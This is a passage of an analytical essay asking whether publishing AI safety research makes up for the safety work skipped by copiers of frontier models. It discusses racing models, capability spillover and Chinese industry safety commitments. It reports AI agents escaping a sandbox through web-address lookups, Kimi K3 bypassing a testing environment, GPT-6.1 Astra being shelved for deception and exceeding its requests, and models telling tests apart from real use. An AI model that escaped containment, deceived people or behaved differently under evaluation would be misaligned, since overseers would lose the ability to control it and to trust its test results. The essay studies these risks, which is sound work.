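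Their paper also reports that one detail of OpenAI's design, implemented exactly as published, gave significantly worse results. They suspected bugs in their own version and used a modification that worked. Other teams have met similar obstacles. Alibaba discards unusually large activations before training, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it does not give the exact threshold. Alibaba also trained on private text, which is one reason why *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained new sparse autoencoders for Qwen models on public text. These researchers got past the obstacles because they already knew the subject well, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. A beginner might not have noticed that the first results were poor.

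Alibaba has used its tools in safety training. The Qwen team looked for safety-related entries that its existing training examples never activated, wrote new examples to activate them, and added these to the training data. *Qwen-Scope* reports that this made an eight-billion-parameter model safer without reducing its general ability. It also credits one of its training settings to the OpenAI paper, so publication clearly contributed something.

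Someone who holds stolen weights has an advantage with these tools, which can still work after a fair amount of change to the model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that autoencoders trained on a model before its chat training worked almost as well afterwards. A study by He and colleagues found the same for Llama, except at the last layer, and so did *DLM-Scope* (2026) for a model that writes by filling in masked words. The tools can also work after compression. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an autoencoder for a small Gemma 3 model left 1.1% of the variation in its activations unexplained. After the researchers removed half the model's weights, the figure rose to 2.4% when they chose the weights with a careful method and 7.7% when they used a cruder one.

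A thief could therefore probably retrain or shrink a stolen model and still use tools made for the original. But these experiments measure how well a tool reproduces activations overall. A thief who trains away refusals may change the few entries that matter most for safety while hardly affecting that score. The originator must also have released the tools, and the large public collections are for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

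A distiller that trains a new model from scratch has to fit new autoencoders, but one that starts from an open model such as Qwen can probably keep using the tools already made for that model.

### Do copiers lack the talent?

Large Chinese developers could probably apply published safety work. Alibaba has built a competitive classifier, used it to retrain a model and fitted autoencoders to seven more. Both projects came out before Anthropic accused the company of distillation, and they are evidence of what a fast follower can do whether or not the accusation is true. A company like this can also recruit from universities where people have done this research, including Peking and Fudan. The invented figure of 0.8 for the share of published work that a copier can apply may be too low for a firm like Alibaba.

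These cases probably make adoption look easier than it is, since teams that try a method and fail seldom publish the attempt. Nearly all the models were also small. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one processor. A model with a trillion parameters would take up two terabytes, and would need 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load, and several times as many to train.

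The claim is much stronger for a small group that holds leaked weights. Such a group may be able to rent enough computing power to run the model but not to retrain it, and may have nobody who has tested a model for dangerous capabilities. It could install a free filter in an afternoon, but it would struggle to fit an autoencoder to a frontier model or to judge whether a change in training had made the model less safe.

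One objection is that a frontier model is a very good programmer, so a group that has copied one could ask it to read the papers, write the code and run the experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that AI systems doing research can already fix some alignment failures. The objection is serious, because a shortage of engineers is less of an obstacle than it was a few years ago.

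But people had already described the failures in that paper well. A group without experience would not know which problems to ask about and would have to trust the copied model's account of its own safety. Testing the model independently has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Experienced staff can look for signs of this, but a group with only the model's help would have to rely on the system it was checking.

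## Whether a copier has reason to adopt safety work

A copier with skilled staff and enough computing power may still decide that safety work is not worth the effort. The optimist's third premise is that the copier will choose to apply whatever safety research it can. Publication affects that choice mainly by making safety work less burdensome, so much depends on which burdens it removes.

### What publication saves

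Suppose a copier is considering one safety measure, such as testing every new model for dangerous capabilities. The knowledge cost, k, is what the copier would spend to work out the method for itself. The running cost, r, pays for the staff and computing power that the tests need. The delay or performance cost, t, is what the copier loses when its model comes out later or does less for users. Let B be the benefit of the measure to the copier itself. Without publication, it adopts the measure if

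B > k + r + t

Once someone has published the method, k disappears and the copier adopts the measure if B > r + t.

With the invented figures k = 30, r = 10 and t = 25, the copier needs a benefit B above 65 to develop the measure itself, and above 35 to adopt a published version. Publication changes the decision only for copiers with a B between 35 and 65. A copier below 35 won't run the tests even with free instructions. A copier above 65 would have developed them anyway, so this part of its safety counts toward S_0, not the offset, although publication saves it 30 that it could spend on something else.

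If benefits were spread evenly from 0 to 100, publication would change the decision of 30% of copiers. But t can rise quickly when a competitor is about to release a model. At t = 75, a copier needs a benefit B above 85 to adopt even a free method, and publication would change the decision of only 15%.

These figures are only illustrative, and the model leaves a lot out. Publication rarely removes all of k, because staff still have to make the method work on their own system. If 12 of the 30 remained, the lower threshold would be 47 instead of 35. Publication can also change the other terms. A free classifier that needs little hardware lowers r, a method that barely affects performance lowers t, and a test that many companies publish may raise B because customers start to expect it. The model also treats adoption as a yes-or-no decision, although a copier could run only a cheap version of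 the test. Finally, it assumes that the copier knows B, which is mostly guesswork for a rare accident.

### Who gets the benefit

Some safety work is profitable. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so even a developer with no interest in safety would train for that. Filters that satisfy a regulator are also profitable, because they keep the product on sale. Chinese rules on political content give firms there a reason to build such filters, which may explain the "censorship-safe" answers that Anthropic says DeepSeek collected.

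With a safeguard against biological weapons, by contrast, the developer pays for the tests, accepts the delay and annoys honest biologists with false alarms, while nearly all the people it protects are strangers. Protection against losing control of a very capable model falls in between, because the developer would suffer from an accident along with everyone else.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this last case. Several labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each lab counts only its own loss and ignores losses to the other labs and the public. With three equal labs, a precaution worth 90 to the group is worth only 30 to the lab that takes it. That is below the threshold of 35 in the example above, so the lab would turn the precaution down even if the method were free.

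Gan's scenario also suggests that the measure with the highest t may protect the most. In the scenario, three racing labs develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field within 18 months of automating machine learning engineering, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If all the labs instead agreed on the pace that suited them best as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Publication can give a copier the results of other people's safety research, but it can't give the copier the extra time.

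Gan took the 75% input from another group's worked example, and the paper presents its numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The advantage of delay also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan assumes half comes from training stronger models and half from having capable models in use. If all of it came from models in use, if those models were equally dangerous at every level of capability, and if safety knowledge grew at a steady rate, going slower would only lengthen the exposure.

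### Four kinds of copier

Publishing safety research probably makes the most difference to a commercial rival. Such a firm has customers to lose and regulators to satisfy, and many safety measures would bring it a moderate benefit. It might well install a free filter that it would not have paid to develop. It is much less likely to hold back a finished model for three months because of an unclear result in a biology test, since it would lose the time it had saved by copying.

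A state military programme has different reasons. It has no use for a model that refuses to discuss weapons and would probably train those refusals away, but it wants a system that obeys orders and can't be turned against its owner. Governments take that problem seriously. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese regulators have planned for a loss of control since 2024, and in September a Chinese diplomat urged governments to approach military AI cautiously. These statements show what a government worries about, but they are not evidence of what any military programme does. A programme with a large budget could also afford k, so publication might save it money without changing its decision. Because it works in secret, it has no customers to lose and no outside testers to find its mistakes.

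Safeguards against misuse work against a criminal group's interests. A gang that wants a model to write malicious software would not adopt a filter that blocks such software, even if the filter were free, and would remove one that came with the weights. The gang may want a few safety measures for its own protection, such as one that stops the model from revealing who is using it. It also wants the model to follow instructions, so it has a use for published methods of training obedience.

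The most favourable case is a careful developer that copies because it believes the originator is reckless. It gives full weight to harm to other people, so a precaution worth 90 to everyone is worth 90 to it, and it would develop the method itself if it had to. It might be as safe as the originator, or safer, without any help. The safety deficit would then be zero or negative, and the formula for the offset would not apply. Publication would still be useful, because a small organisation that saves k on one measure can afford another.

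There are reasons to doubt that many copiers are like this. Any developer in a race can tell itself that it is the careful one. A developer that has stolen weights can't easily hire openly, invite auditors or join the industry's arrangements for sharing safety information. It would also lose influence by falling behind, so it too has a reason not to delay. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

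### How a race lowers safety effort

Competition can make developers less careful even when they would all prefer to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple model in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

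Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

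s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least e × n, where n is the number of teams, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half.

Both teams would do better if both were careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to show that a team's average payoff is proportional to the expected level of safety, so raising that level from 0.5 to 1 would double both teams' average payoffs. But neither team will be more careful on its own, because the other would then have a better chance of winning.

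The formulas in the 2013 paper give these chances of disaster, in per cent, when μ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there is more enmity between teams. It is also more likely when there are more teams, though adding teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and μ, the importance of skill, is high. Raising μ always reduces the danger, because a team gains less by skimping on safety when skill matters more. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know none. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second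 team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. So if a copier halves the originator's narrow lead, the originator halves its safety level.

OpenAI's framework allows this kind of response, but *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" even after adjusting them.

The only drawback of safety in this model is lost ground in the race, which corresponds to t. Both k and r are zero. Publishing a safety method would change a team's choice only if the method let teams be equally safe while losing less ground.

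### Objections to the racing model

In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a copier, which usually arrives second, would harm nobody by being careless. In reality, a second careless developer can cause an accident of its own. The model also sets each team's capability independently, whereas a copier gets much of its capability from the originator. The model is therefore more useful for explaining the pressure on originators than the danger from copiers.

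Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model, in which every team feels the same enmity towards every other and chooses its level of safety once instead of reacting to the others over time. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant objected that a team needs some safety for its AI to work in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. The objection is sound for safety work that customers notice, but weaker for precautions against rare disasters, because an AI can work well for years without them.

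Other models give less gloomy results. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but they won't race if it is high, because both can see that racing would ruin them. In Gan's own model, labs that publish every capability discovery at once slow down to the pace they would have agreed on, since nobody can get ahead. Copying might also remove the reward for being first if it were instant and complete, but in practice it takes time and is incomplete, so a lead is still worth having.

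Developers could also agree to be careful. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from going faster. A copier that has not signed the accord has not committed even to its controls and audits.

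### What a copier has to fear

An optimist can reply that copiers have self-interested reasons to want safety, since they also fear accidents, lost customers and losing control of their own systems. Copiers' models can be dangerous too. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the fast follower Moonshot, bypassed the British AI Security Institute's testing environment in August. A company that runs thousands of such agents has good reason to monitor them, since it would be among the first victims if they misbehaved.

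*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a model that can be applied to lost customers. In each round, teams share a market in proportion to their speed. Careless teams are faster and save the cost of precautions, but outsiders may expose them, and an exposed team earns nothing in that round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) makes the same assumption. Suppose, with invented figures, that two teams share a market worth 100, precautions cost 10, and a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Against a careful rival, a team earns 40 if it is careful and, on average, 60(1 − p) if it is careless, where p is the chance of exposure. The careless team therefore earns more if p is below one third.

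The threshold is lower if the rival is careless. A careful team then earns 30 + 60p, because it has the whole market to itself whenever outsiders expose the rival, while a careless team earns 50(1 − p). Care is therefore more profitable once p is above about 0.18. Fear of losing customers can motivate care even in a careless industry, if exposure is likely enough. The calculation covers a single round and ignores any prize for finishing first. Such a prize would raise both thresholds.

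Fear of losing customers gives a copier the least reason to adopt safety measures that outsiders can't check. If its chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, the failure is likely to be exposed, because anyone can test for it and journalists often do. But outsiders can't see whether the copier monitors the agents it uses internally, or whether it ran a test and ignored the result.

People also don't always respond to danger in proportion to its size. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of people played a race of at least five rounds. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them a step and a half and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players often chose unsafe moves even in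 the 90% group, and the researchers found no significant difference between that group and the 60% group. A measure of each player's attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor, as players were substantially more likely to choose an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. The players also risked only their winnings in a game, while companies pay people to assess risks. Still, the players bore the whole risk themselves, whereas a copier bears only part of the risk of a catastrophe and so has less reason to be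 careful.

The optimist's reply therefore holds for frequent and visible failures, such as agents that damage a customer's data, because a copier would want to prevent these anyway and would gladly use published tools. The reply is much less convincing for preventing misuse that harms strangers, or for delaying a model because something might go wrong.

### Authority to stop a profitable project

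A company may have good reason to act on a bad test result and still not act, because the people who ran the test can't overrule the people who want to release the model. Acting on the result takes institutional will, which means that someone has the authority to stop a profitable project and is prepared to use it. OpenAI had to show such will several times in 2026.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its hacking ability, which the company had judged a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. According to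 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that risk level, so the company followed its written policy in this case.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to work without internet access, found that it could send queries to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI stopped that training run and then, according to its incident report, "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company resumed on 1 October.

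While that pause was in force, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October for ChatGPT and for Codex, the company's programming tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

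These decisions are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop profitable work, but OpenAI made them under pressure. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it had since admitted to dozens of other incidents. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, as Condon (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, although President Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes". The sacrifice was also limited, since the September pause lasted less than two weeks and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

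A developer's willingness to do safety work can also fade. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, Axios reports. If a company that has made safety central to its reputation finds such a promise hard to keep, a copier whose reputation depends less on safety will probably find it harder.

A copier can read how OpenAI organises its safety work in the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), highlighted one of the safeguards, a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Competent engineers could build the halting system, and a manager could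 require the documents. But someone still has to give the order, and at a copier that person has probably already decided that speed was worth breaking the rules for.

Suppose a thief had taken the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved it. The thief would have learned from the news that OpenAI's researchers considered the model too deceptive to release. To act on that warning, the thief would have had to give up using the stolen model.

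## Whether publishing safety work also speeds up rivals

The news that warned other developers about GPT-6.1 Astra also told competitors how capable a model OpenAI had trained. Published safety work can have the same double effect, so a fair estimate of the offset has to subtract any harm that publication does. If H is that harm, on the same scale as the safety levels, then

net offset = (S_pub − S_0 − H) / (S_orig − S_0)

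In the earlier invented example, publication raised a copier from 20 to about 33, on a scale where the originator is at 100. If publication also did 5 points of harm, the net offset would fall from 0.17 to about 0.11. If it did more than about 13 points of harm, the net offset would be negative.

### Safety methods that make models more useful

Capability spillover is a gain in capability as a by-product of safety research. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment method that trains models using people's judgments of their outputs. Researchers who worried about alignment helped develop it, and it also made chatbots better products.

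A developer can use RLHF to make a model helpful without also using it to make the model safe. OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only then to make it refuse harmful requests. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) quotes a tester who found that the early version tried to satisfy any request, however vicious, and once suggested assassinating leading figures in AI. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but a copier could stop after the first round and have a model that many customers would pay for.

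People who know the field disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post by a researcher who had worked on the method, argues that it mattered little commercially because training on good examples works nearly as well. A commenter replied that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion into AI. The researcher answered that this was only 2–5% of the commenter's estimate of total investment, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed progress by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the $10 billion would speed up advanced AI several times as much as ordinary investment.

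The commenter also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which seemed to have failed commercially without RLHF. But that comparison relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney. The estimate in weeks is also for a product launch, and publishing a method may have had a much smaller effect. The researcher believed that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, in which case the early work brought forward both its benefits and its harms.

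This is a problem for the optimist's third premise, because the safety methods that a copier has commercial reasons to adopt are also the ones with the most spillover. Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to fund work that reduces risk a lot compared with how much it improves the product, because companies will pay for the rest themselves. That advice makes sense for funders, but a copier has little commercial reason to use the work they would fund.

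### Warnings that reveal progress

A developer may also publish a warning about a danger it has found. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders fix them. Competitors learned from the same announcement that such a model was possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma with two laboratories, A and B.

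A knows whether its tests have found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether it has reached an important research milestone, and what a warning would cost to prepare. B knows none of this. A can warn the public only if it has evidence, but it can always keep quiet. The warning contains no performance figures, but B knows that advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangers. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding have reached the milestone, compared with 10% of the others.

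After a warning, defenders reduce the danger and B decides whether to speed up its research. B has more to gain from speeding up if A is advanced but close enough to catch. The confirmed danger is a reason for B to be careful, so in the example B speeds up only if it thinks A is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If A gives no warning, it could be hiding something, but only 22% of laboratories in the example are advanced, so B keeps to its planned pace.

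B cannot be sure from a warning that A is advanced. If every laboratory with evidence gave a warning, B would think A 70% likely to be advanced after hearing one, and would always speed up. But advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so more of them would keep quiet. Warnings would then come mainly from less advanced laboratories, and B would have no reason to speed up. The model therefore settles where B speeds up after some warnings but not others, and 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories.

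Now suppose that a government rewards A for giving a warning. More laboratories warn, but B also speeds up after a larger share of the warnings. In Ding's example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and B's speeding up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore help only if B speeds up after fewer than three-quarters of them. Ding's formulas give these results, on a scale where preparing a warning costs between 0 and 12:

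| Reward | Laboratories that warn | Warnings after which B speeds up | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

A small reward helps because A ignores the harm an accident would do to others and would otherwise warn too rarely. A large reward does harm because B reacts to almost every warning. All these changes are small compared with the example's 3.6% accident risk when nobody can give warnings, and the figures are illustrative.

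In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if A gets no reward for giving them. A would suffer from an accident too, so it warns, and provokes B, only when the defenders' work is worth more than the added danger. But publicity is also a reward, and OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's announcement "fear-based marketing". Warnings may also fail to reduce the risk if B's haste endangers people whose losses A ignores.

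Ding finds that a confidential channel to defenders helps greatly, even if it reaches fewer of them. With a reward of 3.25, B speeds up after 61% of public warnings when there is no such channel and after about 8% when there is one. If B reacted more often, advanced laboratories would report only in private. The channel also increases the reduction in accident risk from 0.024 to 0.159 points.

Developers react to news of progress. Ding notes that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were not a safety warning, though, and the public record does not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. A warning might be more directly useful to a copier, which could learn from it which model was worth stealing or distilling.

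### When knowing more makes a race safer

Knowledge of a rival's progress can also make a race less intense. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting luck affect who wins. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but take less care over safety when they learn they are close. If a small lead almost guarantees victory and the states are bitter rivals, public knowledge of capabilities can make a disaster more likely than if each state knows only its own. If luck matters more, public knowledge makes the race safer.

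Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind and hurried to launch its own satellite by January. By contrast, secrecy sped up the race to build long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

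According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a small lead probably matters more when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Language models are developed this way, and the leading Chinese developers are only months behind, so disclosure may make the frontier AI race more dangerous. But developers advertise their models' abilities at launch anyway, so rivals learn little more from a system card published the same day, though they learn much more from a warning about an unreleased model.

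Gan cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that two firms have more trouble keeping to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. Publishing test results could therefore help careful developers trust one another to slow down, even if it also informs copiers.

### Confidence to move faster

Better safety methods may also persuade a developer to use a system it would otherwise have left alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait, use a cautious version of a risky technology, or use the most powerful version they can build. In one example, one state is ahead and the rivalry is mild. If each use of the most powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, both states may wait, and the overall chance of disaster can be as low as about 4%. If research lowers the 22% to 16%, neither state waits, and the overall chance of disaster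 rises to about 17%.

Once both states are using the most powerful version, any further improvement in its safety lowers the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have taken the risk anyway. Publication is therefore unlikely to make a reckless copier more reckless, and is more likely to backfire with a cautious developer that is waiting for a reason to go ahead.

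Guest and colleagues call a similar problem the "dangerous valley". Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would gain 10 from releasing a model, but a disaster would cause a loss of 100 to the developer and 1,000 to everyone together. At a 20% risk of disaster, the developer's expected loss is 20, which exceeds the gain, so it withholds the model. If published methods cut the risk to 5%, its expected loss falls to 5 and it releases the model, although the expected loss to everyone is 50. The release is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 1%. A false sense of security, for example from a misleading audit score, can have the same effect even if the model is no safer.

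### What rival countries could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., April 2025) discusses four risks of cooperation. Joint research could advance AI capabilities everywhere or help one rival more than the other. It could also expose secrets about other technologies, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

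Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and shared protocols to be less risky than shared infrastructure or evaluations. Verification means checking a developer's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Most of these checks do not improve the model, although inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security. Protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents, mostly record what all parties already know.

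Infrastructure is riskier because computing clusters and general research software are as useful for building stronger models as for studying safety. Evaluations can require secret knowledge, for example about cyberattacks, and a good test of a dangerous capability would help someone trying to develop that capability. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, such as telling it to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

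These judgements apply only partly to publication. A published paper gives nobody access to the author's computers, so the risk of sabotage is smaller, but the author cannot choose who reads it. Bucknall and colleagues also ranked the four areas by what might leak and did not set out to compare their benefits, so the ranking is little help in judging how much safety a copier would gain.

Their paper describes a safety measure that a leader could share at little risk. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. RLHF is riskier to share because the same training makes a model both safer and more useful.

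### The cost of withholding

Keeping safety work secret also does harm, because every developer then has less to draw on. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether it would help to think of AI safety as a public good, something many people can use without using it up. Safety research partly fits that description. For example, the Fudan team and Alibaba both drew on OpenAI's interpretability research. If OpenAI had kept that research private, it might have denied copiers some help, but it would also have slowed people trying to make models safer.

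As a compromise, Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings that could also advance capabilities only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This is probably sensible for the most dangerous findings, and Ding's model supports it for warnings. But it excludes copiers, so findings shared this way do almost nothing to make up for their missing safety work.

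A leader could also share its research conditionally. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a lagging competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader cannot offer discoveries it has already published. Such a bargain might work with a government-backed fast follower, but it would hardly work with a thief.

### The best material to publish

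Publishing safety frameworks, incident-reporting standards and verification methods probably improves safety the most relative to how much it helps rivals build more capable models. Filters and tests for ordinary harmful requests come next. They do little to make a model more capable, though attackers can study a published filter. Auditing software and interpretability tools are harder to rank, because a developer that understands its model better may also be able to make it more capable. General training methods such as RLHF can greatly improve both safety and rivals' capabilities. The worst candidates for publication are techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities, detailed tests of weapons knowledge, and early disclosure of what an unreleased model can do. Developers should usually share these in confidence with people who can reduce the danger.

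Only the top and bottom of this ranking are reasonably firm, and even those depend on judgement, because nobody has measured how much safety each kind of material adds or how much capability it leaks. The order could also depend on who is copying. A framework leaks almost nothing, but it adds no safety if the copier ignores it. A commercial copier might gain more safety from RLHF, despite the capability spillover, because it would use the technique.

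## The Chinese safety commitments of 2024 and what the signatories did next

Safety frameworks are easy to copy and give competitors little help, so they are a good place to check whether published safety research makes up for the safety work that fast followers don't do. The best-documented case among fast followers began in December 2024, when 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

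### What the companies promised

The alliance is an industry body guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories include the developers Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, 01.AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), along with ByteDance's Volcano Engine. The others are Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm, Ant Group, the security company 360, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. Not all the signatories build frontier models. Megvii, for example, is best known for image recognition.

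Anthropic later accused three of the signatories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, of distilling its models. It also accused Moonshot, which is not among the first signatories. Because accusations are not proof, the three signatories' conduct is only tentative evidence about fast followers.

In the first of six clauses, the companies promise to put a named leader in charge of safety, set up a specialised team and manage risk from development to use. They also promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate precautions with open-source models. Under Clause II, experts test each model before its release or update, partly by attacking it as a hostile user would (red-teaming). For large models, the companies prioritise testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

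In Clause III, the companies agree to look for poisoned training data, which someone has altered to corrupt the model, and to encrypt users' data and restrict access to it. Clause IV commits them to regularly trying to break into their own infrastructure and to having a plan for responding to incidents. Clause V commits them to telling the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries. In Clause VI, they promise to research newer risks, including those from AI agents and robots, and to share the findings.

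The Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. In English, "security" usually means protection against hackers, and "safety" means preventing a model from causing harm. Clauses III and IV are mostly about security. A company could therefore report many *anquan* measures, most of them encryption and access controls, and have done little to find out whether its model is dangerous.

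### How the promises compare with Seoul's

Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, so at least three companies have made both sets of promises.

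| Chinese clause | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation and risk | A safety leader and team, risk "baselines", precautions for open-source models | Assigned roles, published thresholds for intolerable risk, and no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below them |
| II. Testing | Expert testing before release or update, with priority for reliability in important industries | Testing for severe and novel threats, with outside evaluators where appropriate |
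| III. Data | Protection against poisoned data and leaks | No comparable commitment |
| IV. Infrastructure | Tests for break-ins, incident response | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders |
| V. Transparency | Public information on safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | Similar public information, more detail for trusted bodies such as governments, and an account of how outsiders take part in assessing risk |
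| VI. Research | Research on new risks, shared publicly, and AI that helps with society's problems | Research on risks to society, and AI that helps with the world's problems |

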